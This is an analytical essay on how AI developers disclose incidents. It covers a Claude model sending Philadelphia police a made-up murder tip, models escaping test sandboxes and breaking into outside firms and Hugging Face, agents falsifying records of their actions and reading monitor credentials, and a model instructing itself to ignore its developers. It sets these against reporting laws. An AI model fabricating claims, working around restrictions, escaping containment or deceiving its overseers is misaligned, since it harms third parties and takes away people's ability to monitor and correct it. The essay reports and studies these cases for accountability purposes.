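Anthropic's later, short silence about a fourth break-in is harder to attribute to ignorance. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, discusses the three break-ins from the July report but not the fourth, which the company had probably found by then. Anthropic published the fourth nine days later, after a much larger search, so this was at most a brief delay in reporting.

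### The Philadelphia tip

At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent Philadelphia's police a tip about an unsolved murder through a form on the department's website. It claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, but it had made up the sighting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page did not contain a description of the killer.

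Anthropic had instructed the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid filling in forms.

The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached a homicide detective. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that officials did not explain why it went to spam. The department had the message in its files but learned what it was only on 7 October, when Anthropic contacted them. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

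That complaint combines the delay in noticing the tip with the delay in reporting it. Anthropic told the police that it discovered the incident on 28 September. If that date is right, Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it, so almost 90% of the 81 days passed before it noticed. The police are right that the total is bad, but faster reporting could have shortened it by nine days at most.

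Nine days is still too long to leave a false tip uncorrected in a murder case. Anthropic could not have known that the website had treated the message as spam, and a detective might have been following it up. A short warning would have been enough. The company may have been busy with other cases, since it also had to notify several government agencies and brief the White House, but that does not explain why the police had to wait for those cases.

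Anthropic published the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report covers four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing restrictions on data, and bypassing limits on the model's own web tool. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company judged that the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

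Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both are reasonable grounds, but leaving out the names makes the report harder to check. The Philadelphia police chose to identify themselves, so readers at least have a second account of when the tip arrived and when the police heard about it.

The tip also shows that the September assurance was narrow. Anthropic had announced that a search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins, and 19 days later it discovered the false tip. The announcement may well have been true. A search for break-ins by models that were supposed to be offline is poorly suited to finding a model that was allowed on the web and misused a form there. But anyone who took the announcement to mean there were no other incidents would have been wrong.

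### Tens of thousands of cases under review

On 26 September, two days before Anthropic discovered the tip, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The tip may have come from that investigation.

Mills's list includes getting past safeguards, creating message boards, escaping test environments, hijacking websites and trying to evade monitors. Some of the cases came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic has published results from an experiment of this kind, in which it gave its Opus 5.5 model tasks that the model could not complete without escaping its test environment. The model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs.

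Mills gives no figure for how many cases caused harm. Her sources said only that most were "not known" to have done so, which doesn't establish that they were harmless, because investigators are still reading the logs. The Philadelphia tip had no known effect until somebody found it and asked the police. Even if most of the cases were harmless, there could still be thousands that caused harm.

Public statements support some of the story. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI's review was under way and going more slowly than the company would have liked. In its October report, published 13 days after the story, Anthropic confirmed that it too had found further incidents, mostly minor ones. But the report covers examples of four kinds of behaviour, so it cannot confirm or correct the total that came from unnamed sources.

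The total is plausible. If one in 10,000 of the transcripts that Anthropic searched contained something an outside evaluator would object to, Anthropic alone would have 48,100 cases. But the total is a poor measure of how much the companies were hiding, because in late September they had not yet read many of these cases and would have judged many others too trivial to publish.

### Why a longer list may mean a better search

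Suppose three developers each have 100 incidents in a year. Developer A detects 60 and publishes all of them. Developer B detects only 10 and publishes all of them. Developer C detects 60 but publishes only 10.

| Developer | Incidents | Detected | Published | Detected but withheld | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| C | 100 | 60 | 10 | 50 | 40 |

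A reader who judges by the published lists will think A is six times as dangerous as B, although their models behave equally badly. A's list is longer because A is better at detecting incidents, as with hospital reporting rates.

B and C publish lists of the same length, but only C hides incidents it knows about. If a journalist uncovers one of B's unpublished incidents, B did not know about it. If the journalist uncovers one of C's at random, the chance that C knew is 50 in 90, or 56%. Readers therefore need to know how well a developer searches before they can interpret a short list. They can then estimate the total number of incidents by dividing the number published by the detection rate. This gives the correct total of 100 for both A and B, but only 17 for C, because the calculation assumes that a developer publishes everything it finds.

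Better detection can also lengthen one developer's list over time. Anthropic's published list of break-ins grew from none to four between 22 July and 9 September, but the fourth had happened in January and the first of the other three in April. Sorted by publication date, they look like a sudden outbreak in late summer. It is better to sort them by when they happened, and to expect recent months to look cleaner than they were.

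Outside testers can also change the count of known incidents. In the tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's July search had found 6 in 141,006. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. But the institute ran these tests itself, so it could report them even if Anthropic's own monitoring was poor.

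By Anthropic's own account, all five incidents in the table above went unnoticed for weeks or longer. These cases show that a developer can stay silent about a serious incident for a long time because it hasn't noticed it. They can't show how often that is the reason for silence, because the table would not include an incident that Anthropic had noticed at once and hidden.

### Failing to look

Developer B has concealed nothing. But if it detects only 10% of its incidents because it never paid for proper monitoring, it is partly to blame for not knowing about the rest.

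Anthropic has admitted much of this. In July it said that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. On 31 August it wrote that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but usually it had only used software to review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The July search makes this worse, because Anthropic already held the evidence and took about a day to find three break-ins in it. Anthropic also had some warning, since in early April it had begun a company-wide security effort, partly because its use of AI agents had outgrown its traditional monitoring. The models it was testing for their ability to hack, with some of their usual safeguards removed, were an obvious thing to monitor.

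In Anthropic's defence, both it and Irregular thought the test environments were sealed, so searching for models that had reached the internet would have seemed less urgent. The risk is also easier to see after Hugging Face than it was in January. That excuses some of the delay over the fourth break-in, but less of the delay over those after the April effort began. Relying on one unchecked setting for tests of this kind was careless.

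Carelessness is still different from deliberately avoiding the truth. American courts sometimes treat *wilful blindness* as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A developer that switched off its logging because it expected to find break-ins would meet that test. Nothing published about Anthropic suggests anything similar, and its search of 481 million transcripts is evidence against it.

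Neglected monitoring makes a developer's silence less reassuring, but it is not evidence of concealment. Bot Mutiny reports that in October Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". By taking this sensible precaution, Anthropic also admitted that there might be more incidents nobody had found.

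## Google in 2026: seven weeks without a public statement

In May 2026 Google's Gemini models got into three companies' systems during a test by Irregular, the security firm that also built the tests in which Anthropic's break-ins happened. Google knew by the end of July but published nothing until 18 September, when it confirmed the incident because the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all admitted to similar incidents, and people had spent the summer wondering whether Google had one too, according to a Chinese report on the *Journal*'s story, 凤凰网's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026).

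### From May to September

Gemini's task was to retrieve information from a fictional company inside a closed test environment. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and that Irregular had left internet access open by mistake. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the same security issues had led to the other developers' incidents, and that the firm had notified all "relevant labs" in late July.

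| Developer | When it learned of its incident | When it published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July, from its own search | 30 July | 6 days |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | 6 days |
| Meta | Late July, by Irregular's account | By 7 August | About 2 weeks at most |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September | About 7 weeks |

Irregular probably told Google about the incident at the end of July, the date given in the Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). 凤凰网 puts it in May, which would make Google's silence about four months long. The later date fits what the other developers reported. Anthropic told Irregular about its own break-ins on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later (OpenAI, 2026). If Google heard on the same day as OpenAI, it knew about the incident for 51 days before confirming it.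 It apparently did not know during the two or three months before Irregular told it.

It is less clear when the three companies found out. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying "we ensured the three entities were made aware". Sabin reports that Adkins's team contacted them. Neither gives a date. Irregular also said in August that it had made sure the affected parties knew, so some of the companies may have heard from Irregular first.

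At least one of the attacked companies may have heard from several developers. Irregular's August post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, says that different models attacked the real company whose name Irregular had accidentally used. That company could have learned in July that Anthropic's model had broken in and still not have known about Google's.

### What outsiders knew in early September

By 7 August, the public knew that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken into outside organisations during Irregular's tests, as Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported. Two other well-known cases, the break-in at Hugging Face and the actions that the UK AI Security Institute documented, did not involve Irregular. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) made this distinction at the time, but a reader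 who missed it would have overestimated how many incidents came from Irregular's tests.

Outsiders could also find out that Google had used Irregular. When the firm raised $80 million in September 2025, it said it was "working side by side" with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. Holmes's *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* listed Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among the developers that had hired Irregular. Irregular also wrote in *Introducing Frontier AI Security* that DeepMind researchers had used its platform for a paper on cyberattacks.

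None of this established that Gemini had taken the faulty test. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) listed three outside testers of its models "and more", but did not name Irregular. EDRM's August 2026 list of Irregular's clients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but not Google. A careful reader would have thought it likely but not certain that Irregular was still testing Gemini.

In early August a reporter asked Irregular whether the problem had affected any other clients, and a spokesperson replied that the firm was still investigating and could not "go into further details" (The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Refusing to answer a direct question is more informative than volunteering nothing, because a firm with good news could easily have shared it. But a testing firm may refuse to discuss its clients whether or not others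 were affected. To illustrate with invented figures, if the probability of another affected client was 50% before the question, and Irregular would decline to answer 95% of the time if there was one and 50% of the time if there wasn't, its refusal would raise that probability to about 66%.

Later that month, Irregular wrote that it had timed its post "to follow public comments from all relevant customers". Anyone who believed this would have concluded that Google was not affected, since Google had made no comment. But Irregular later said it had told every affected developer in July, so it knew about Google when it published the post. Further down in the post, it wrote that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosures, but few readers would have caught the hint that others had not.

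Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, or its sentence about customers may have referred only to those who planned to comment. The sentence was still misleading, and it did more harm to readers who trusted the firm than to suspicious ones. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained when the post came out that an outside reader could not falsify anything in it (The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). Outsiders could eventually test the sentence about customers, but only because the *Journal* found out about Google.

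### Whether suspicion of Google was sound

Google had probably used the same supplier, for the same kind of test, as three developers that had reported incidents. This is a *shared exposure*, a hazard that reaches several developers from a common source. It made Google's position different from that of a developer known only to have an empty record.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 developers are in Google's position in early September and 80 of them have had an incident. Fifty of the 80 have published a report of it.

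| What happened | Developers out of 100 | Share of the 50 silent developers |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 20 | 40% |
| Unnoticed incident | 4 | 8% |
| Incident judged not reportable | 12 | 24% |
| Delayed report | 6 | 12% |
| Concealed incident | 8 | 16% |
| Published incident | 50 | none |

Of the 50 silent developers, 30 have had an incident, so the probability that a given silent developer has had one is 60%. The probability that it knows of an incident and has not published it is 52% (26 in 50). The probability of concealment is 16%, double the 8% a reader would have started with.

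Based on the shared exposure alone, the probability that Google had an incident was 80%. Google's silence lowered it to 60%, because most developers that had an incident disclosed it. An incident was still more likely than not, but the silence was not a reason to suspect one.

Silence raises the probability of concealment much more here than in the example of 100 developer-quarters, because only half of the developers here are silent. A silent developer is still more likely to have had no incident, or to have judged one not reportable, than to have concealed one.

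The probabilities also change as other developers publish. Suppose that by 5 August only 25 of the 50 developers that eventually publish had done so. Of the 75 still silent, 55 (73%) would have had an incident and 8 (11%) would be concealing one. Once the other 25 publish, the probability that a silent developer had an incident falls to 60%, while the probability that it is concealing one rises to 16%. As Google stayed silent through August, readers should therefore have become less sure that it had an incident, but more suspicious that it was concealing one if it did.

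All of this depends on the 80% figure, which may be too high for two reasons. First, outsiders heard only from the clients that came forward, and Irregular had not published how many took the test. Three incidents among three clients would suggest that the test affected nearly everyone who took it, but three among ten would not. Second, Google might not have taken the test at all. If that possibility halves the number of developers with an incident, along with every incident row in the table, 75 developers are silent and only 15 of them have had an incident. The probability of an incident at a silent developer is then 20%, and the probability of concealment is about 5%.

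Irregular's figures give a similar range. It said that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and that it typically ran at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. If each simulation had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident, a developer with 5,000 simulations would have a 39% chance of at least one, and a developer with 16,000 would have an 80% chance. This assumption is crude because most of the incidents came from a single scenario, so a developer's risk depended on how often its models ran that scenario.

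In early September, it was reasonable to think that Google might well have an unpublished incident and to ask the company about it, but not to state that it had one, let alone that it was covering one up. The *Journal* did ask, which was far more useful than drawing inferences from the silence. Google turned out to have had an incident, but that does not show that 60% was the right estimate, since this could also have happened if the right estimate had been 20%.

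### Google's reason for not publishing

Google told the *Journal* that it had not disclosed the incident because it was not an example of misalignment. It called the episode "mistaken identity", saying the models mistook real companies for part of the exercise and stopped each time they realised their error. "In this case, the model acted appropriately", Adkins said, according to Bot Mutiny. Google also compared Gemini to ethical hackers who find flaws for companies that offer rewards, 凤凰网 reports. It says the models did no damage, and Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that they reportedly retrieved no information.

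The Verge, whose reporting Bot Mutiny summarises, noted that Adkins did not explain why a model that left its test environment and targeted outsiders was not misaligned. Jack Cable, head of the AI security firm Corridor, told the *Journal* that the underlying problem is that "models are going outside the bounds of what they should be doing". Kai Chen of OpenAI told the paper that a finding can be worth sharing even if it caused no harm and revealed no wider pattern. That is a good principle, although Chen was promoting OpenAI's new reporting procedure and OpenAI had itself kept quiet about the German wiki.

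Google's reason concerns whether the models were misaligned, which bears on why they acted as they did. But the incident matters because three companies had strangers' software in their systems, whatever the cause. The same reason would have excused the other developers from publishing. OpenAI blamed a misconfigured test, and Anthropic at first played down misalignment too, but both published.

The comparison with ethical hackers is only partly accurate. Ethical hackers report what they find, and Google says the three companies were told. But they also work with permission, which none of these companies had given Gemini.

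A better argument for Google is that a fourth announcement would have added little. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) comes close to making it. On this view, a connection left open by a single supplier is news about how developers manage suppliers, whereas four developers independently losing control of their models would be news about what models can do. The public had already heard the news about suppliers by August. But a fourth announcement would still have helped outsiders tell how much of the industry depended on one firm's settings, because for that they needed to know which developers the fault had reached.

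The claim that the models stopped is also hard to check. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) notes that Google has named neither the companies nor the Gemini model. Anthropic had to withdraw its first account of what its own models believed, and outsiders have no transcripts of Google's three cases. If the claim is true, Google's incidents were milder than its rivals', and by the logic of unravelling Google should have been keen to disclose them. Perhaps it judged that any headline about Gemini hacking companies would hurt it more than the comparison with its rivals would help. Staying silent for that reason would be a publicity decision, even if Google also sincerely believed that the models had behaved well.

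### Not reportable or concealed

By its own account, Google knew about the incident from late July, so failure to notice it doesn't explain the silence after that. Google has not claimed to have been preparing a report, which also rules out a delayed report. A confidential report to an authority remains possible, since according to The Record, neither Irregular nor its customers had said in August whether they had notified regulators. If we set that possibility aside, 20 of the invented developers still match Google's case. Of these, 12 judged their incident not reportable and 8 concealed it, so the probability of concealment is 40%.

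Some of what is known about Google raises that figure, and some lowers it. Google told the three companies about the incident even though they were free to talk to the press, which would have been a risk for a developer set on secrecy. When the *Journal* asked, Google confirmed the incident and attributed its explanation to a named senior executive. Unlike Cruise, Google also had no obvious duty to publish.

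However, Google must have known that people were interested. Three rivals had published accounts of the same fault, the press had covered them for weeks, and a reporter had publicly asked Irregular who else was affected. Google also benefited from appearing to be the large developer without an incident, and it explained its silence only after ending it. An explanation given that late is weak evidence, because a developer that had hidden the incident would probably have given the same one.

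If Google had publicly said in August that its models had no such incidents, that would have been concealment by misdescription. None of the coverage of its September confirmation mentions such a denial. Reporters were already asking why Google had kept quiet and would very likely have mentioned one, so its absence from the coverage is fairly good evidence that Google never made one.

The facts therefore support the conclusion that Google knew about the incident and judged it not reportable. They establish that Google chose not to publish, but they don't establish that it did so to keep the incident from people entitled to know, so calling it a cover-up goes beyond the evidence.

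Google's internal messages from late July and August would be the best evidence of whether it concealed the incident. The innocent explanation would be much stronger if staff applied a written rule that predated the incident and limited publication to misalignment, especially if they had left other cases unpublished under the same rule, both embarrassing and not. It would be much weaker if they first worried about headlines and then looked for a category that did not require publication. It also matters when the three companies learned of the incident and whether anybody asked them to keep quiet. If Google told them within days, the people with the best claim to know did not have to wait long. If it told them only after the *Journal* called, Google's account would be hard to believe.

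More narrowly, the transcripts would show whether the models actually stopped when they recognised a real company, and so whether staff who read them could honestly have called the behaviour appropriate.

### Meta, xAI and a possible fifth developer

Meta should not be counted among the silent developers, because it said in early August that one of its models had reached the internet during one of Irregular's tests and broken into a third party's service. Meta blamed the test's configuration.

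xAI, the developer of the Grok models, appears to have said nothing about whether its models have done anything similar in tests. Its incident record is not empty, however. OECD's *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* (2026) describes a July incident in which the company's coding tool sent users' private code to cloud storage without their consent, and xAI disabled the feature. That was a fault in a product on sale, so it is little guide to what happens in xAI's tests.

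The 60% figure rests on the shared exposure to Irregular, so Google's incident is not a reason to apply it to xAI. None of the client lists that gave reason to suspect Google includes xAI. Without a known link to Irregular, xAI's silence is closer to ordinary silence and hardly changes the probability of either an incident or concealment.

Irregular has confirmed that the incidents at all four developers came from one issue. There could still be a fifth developer, and given what Irregular wrote in August about "all relevant customers", its silence about a fifth is weak evidence that there isn't one. A list of every client whose models ran the faulty scenario, including those with no incident, would show whether there was a fifth and how good a guess 80% was.

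## Reporting laws in the United States and Europe: what the public record leaves out

Google published nothing about Gemini's break-ins for seven weeks, and American law probably did not require it to report them even to a regulator. The lack of a public report is weak evidence of concealment if no law required a report, or if the report went to an office that keeps it confidential. Both situations are common under the laws in force in December 2026.

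Most of these laws are new. By July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California enacted its law, SB 53, that September, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own.

| Law | In force | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
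| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | From early 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From early 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| European Union, AI Act | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay |

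There is no federal equivalent, although Merken and Scarcella mention a bill that would make companies report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, but most of the known break-ins by AI agents did not expose such information.

### What California requires

SB 53 applies to developers of *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a critical safety incident as any one of the following:

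1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

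A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

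Stolen weights and loss of control therefore count only if somebody is hurt. A catastrophic risk probably could not materialise without a disaster, so deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that clearly counts when nobody is hurt.

The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so the deadline never starts for an incident the developer doesn't notice. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a portal that the public can also use. The developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent danger to life, the developer must instead alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

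SB 53 keeps these reports confidential by exempting them from California's public records law, although officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send Cal OES summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and these are confidential too. Cal OES may therefore know a good deal about a developer whose public record is empty.

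Cal OES's web page for the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no count of the reports received. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

### Two break-ins tested against California's definition

Fischer and Presta judged in November 2026 that no breakout had clearly met the state laws' definition. The table compares OpenAI's two best-documented break-ins with that definition.

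| Part of the definition | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights, with death or injury | No reported injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight, but no harm on the required scale | The same |
| Loss of control, with death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt | The agent exceeded its task, but nobody was hurt |
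| Deception of the developer | Arguable | No published evidence of it |

The Medicare break-in meets none of the criteria. The Hugging Face breach comes closer, because METR found that some of the agents falsified parts of the record of their actions. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, since OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the agents also read the credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert.

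On the other hand, the falsifications did not hide the attack, and reading a credential is not deception. A lawyer for OpenAI could also argue that the agents were trying to learn how the test was scored, not to subvert monitoring. Even if that argument failed, somebody would still have to decide whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". California officials said the breach fell below the threshold. That reading is reasonable but not the only possible one, so Fischer and Presta's "clearly" is well chosen.

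In September, OpenAI published a case in which an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developers' messages. This case may fit the deception provision better than either break-in. If the model was trying to escape its developers' control, the only remaining question would be whether the incident involved catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to answer that question and has an obvious interest in answering no. But an honest developer could easily reach the same answer, so when a developer has filed nothing about an incident it knew of, the most likely explanation is that it judged the incident not reportable.

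New York and Illinois will have a much shorter deadline but essentially the same definition. The Medicare break-in did not qualify, so neither a 15-day nor a 72-hour limit would have required a report to a regulator. If it had qualified, and the limit had run from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had a record of the break-in, the report would have been due by 27 August under the 15-day limit and by 15 August under the 72-hour limit.

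### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta describe it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

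The accord is voluntary, and an auditor who finds an unreported break-in might tell only the company. Still, an auditor who searches a developer's logs could reduce the number of unnoticed incidents, which no reporting deadline can do. How much this helps readers will depend on whether auditors publish what they looked for and how many incidents they found.

### The European duty and the Hugging Face dispute

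Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. According to DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

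- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is broader than California's, because one death is enough and damage to property need not approach $1 billion. It is also vaguer, and DLA Piper notes that the industry has criticised its undefined terms. The definition doesn't mention break-ins to computer systems.

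The EU's code of practice fills part of that gap for developers that signed it, including OpenAI. It gives them five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission has also issued guidance that counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance isn't binding.

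Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. Fischer and Presta doubt it, because the breach caused none of the four kinds of harm. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

A separate dispute concerns the models. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from a European think tank, argues that the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that Article 55 covers only models already on it. OpenAI's technical report attributes much of the activity to a model it used only internally. But it also names a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out is on sale in Europe. (California avoids this dispute, since SB 53 covers models that a developer uses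 only internally.)

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agrees with cep. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as in service because it escaped a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

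The comparison makes sense as policy, since a victim suffers the same damage whether or not the attacking model was on sale. On the wording of the Act, Scannell and cep have a strong case about the internal model and a weaker one about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also signed a code with a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, so it would have found it awkward to claim that no report was due. It reported the breach to the AI Office despite the legal doubt.

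### Reports the public cannot see

OpenAI did not formally report every incident that outsiders exposed. In September, researchers said that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm that they had attempted the exploit. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* cites a Commission spokesperson who said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company but had received no formal report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading the duty to report narrowly. That is plausible, but a developer that sincerely found no attack would have had nothing serious to report, however the duty is read.

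The German wiki case shows how little the public can learn about incident reports. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed that OpenAI filed a report on the case. Later in September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not filed one. Both accounts seem to come from the same Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one outlet may have misunderstood which incident the warning concerned.

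According to The Next Web, Regnier would not say when OpenAI had filed. A report filed in August would show that OpenAI told the AI Office before outside researchers exposed the wiki on 4 September, while one filed after the exposure would show only that OpenAI responded to it. A public list of filing dates would settle the question without revealing any technical details.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, accepts that OpenAI reported the wiki but doubts that the law required it. He notes that signatories of the code recognise that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it easier to report a doubtful case. He also finds that the code requires developers to consider near misses when they reassess their safety measures, but does not require them to report those near misses. A developer may therefore keep a useful log of near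 misses that neither the AI Office nor the public sees.

### The state of the European inquiry

In October 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny reports that the office had found the documents the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

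The European Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December, although Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the matter an investigation, as have others since. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but it has not found that either company broke the law.

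An information request is the mildest of the AI Office's three enforcement powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, but a company can be fined for an incomplete or misleading reply. That makes an omission from a reply much better evidence of concealment than an omission from a company's website. If the AI Office asked for every break-in since January and a developer left out one that its staff had already documented, the developer could not easily claim it thought nobody wanted to know. Outsiders will rarely be able to spot such an omission, though, unless the Commission publishes the questions and answers.

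### What an empty first summary from Cal OES would show

If Cal OES's first annual summary lists no incidents, that would mean only that the office had reviewed no reports of critical safety incidents by the time of writing. Developers may have had no such incidents, failed to notice them, judged them below the reporting threshold, or withheld them. A report filed in late December might still be awaiting review. And if Cal OES accepts a federal reporting scheme as equivalent, as SB 53 permits, developers could comply by reporting under that scheme instead.

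Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 10% chance of a qualifying incident in 2026. If one occurred, the developer had a 50% chance of noticing it and, having noticed it, an 80% chance of reporting it in time. The incident would then have had a 40% chance of reaching the summary, so an empty summary would lower the probability that one occurred from 10% to about 6%.

Readers could learn almost nothing about break-ins from an empty summary. If none of the known 2026 cases involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta met the definition, one would expect an empty summary even though all of those cases happened that year. It would not be evidence that 2026 was a safe year or that there was a cover-up.

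An incident's absence from the summary would be suspicious only if it contradicted other evidence. If a court had established that a developer lost control of a frontier model in March, that somebody was injured, and that the developer knew by April, the incident should appear in the summary. If it didn't, that would be a good reason to ask the developer and Cal OES what had happened to the report.

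A summary that included an incident would also be hard to use, because it would not name the developer. If SB 53 covered ten developers and the summary recorded one incident, a reader with no other information could assign each developer only a 10% chance of being responsible. The report might have come from a member of the public instead of the developer, since both can use the portal.

### Changes that would make silence more informative

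The most obvious change is to widen the definition of a reportable incident. A duty to report any unauthorised access to someone else's systems would cover both the Hugging Face and Medicare portal cases, whether or not anybody was hurt. The OECD's incident monitor already works more like this. Its *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) labels the breach an incident because a malfunction led directly to a cyberattack. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and its developers every year, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

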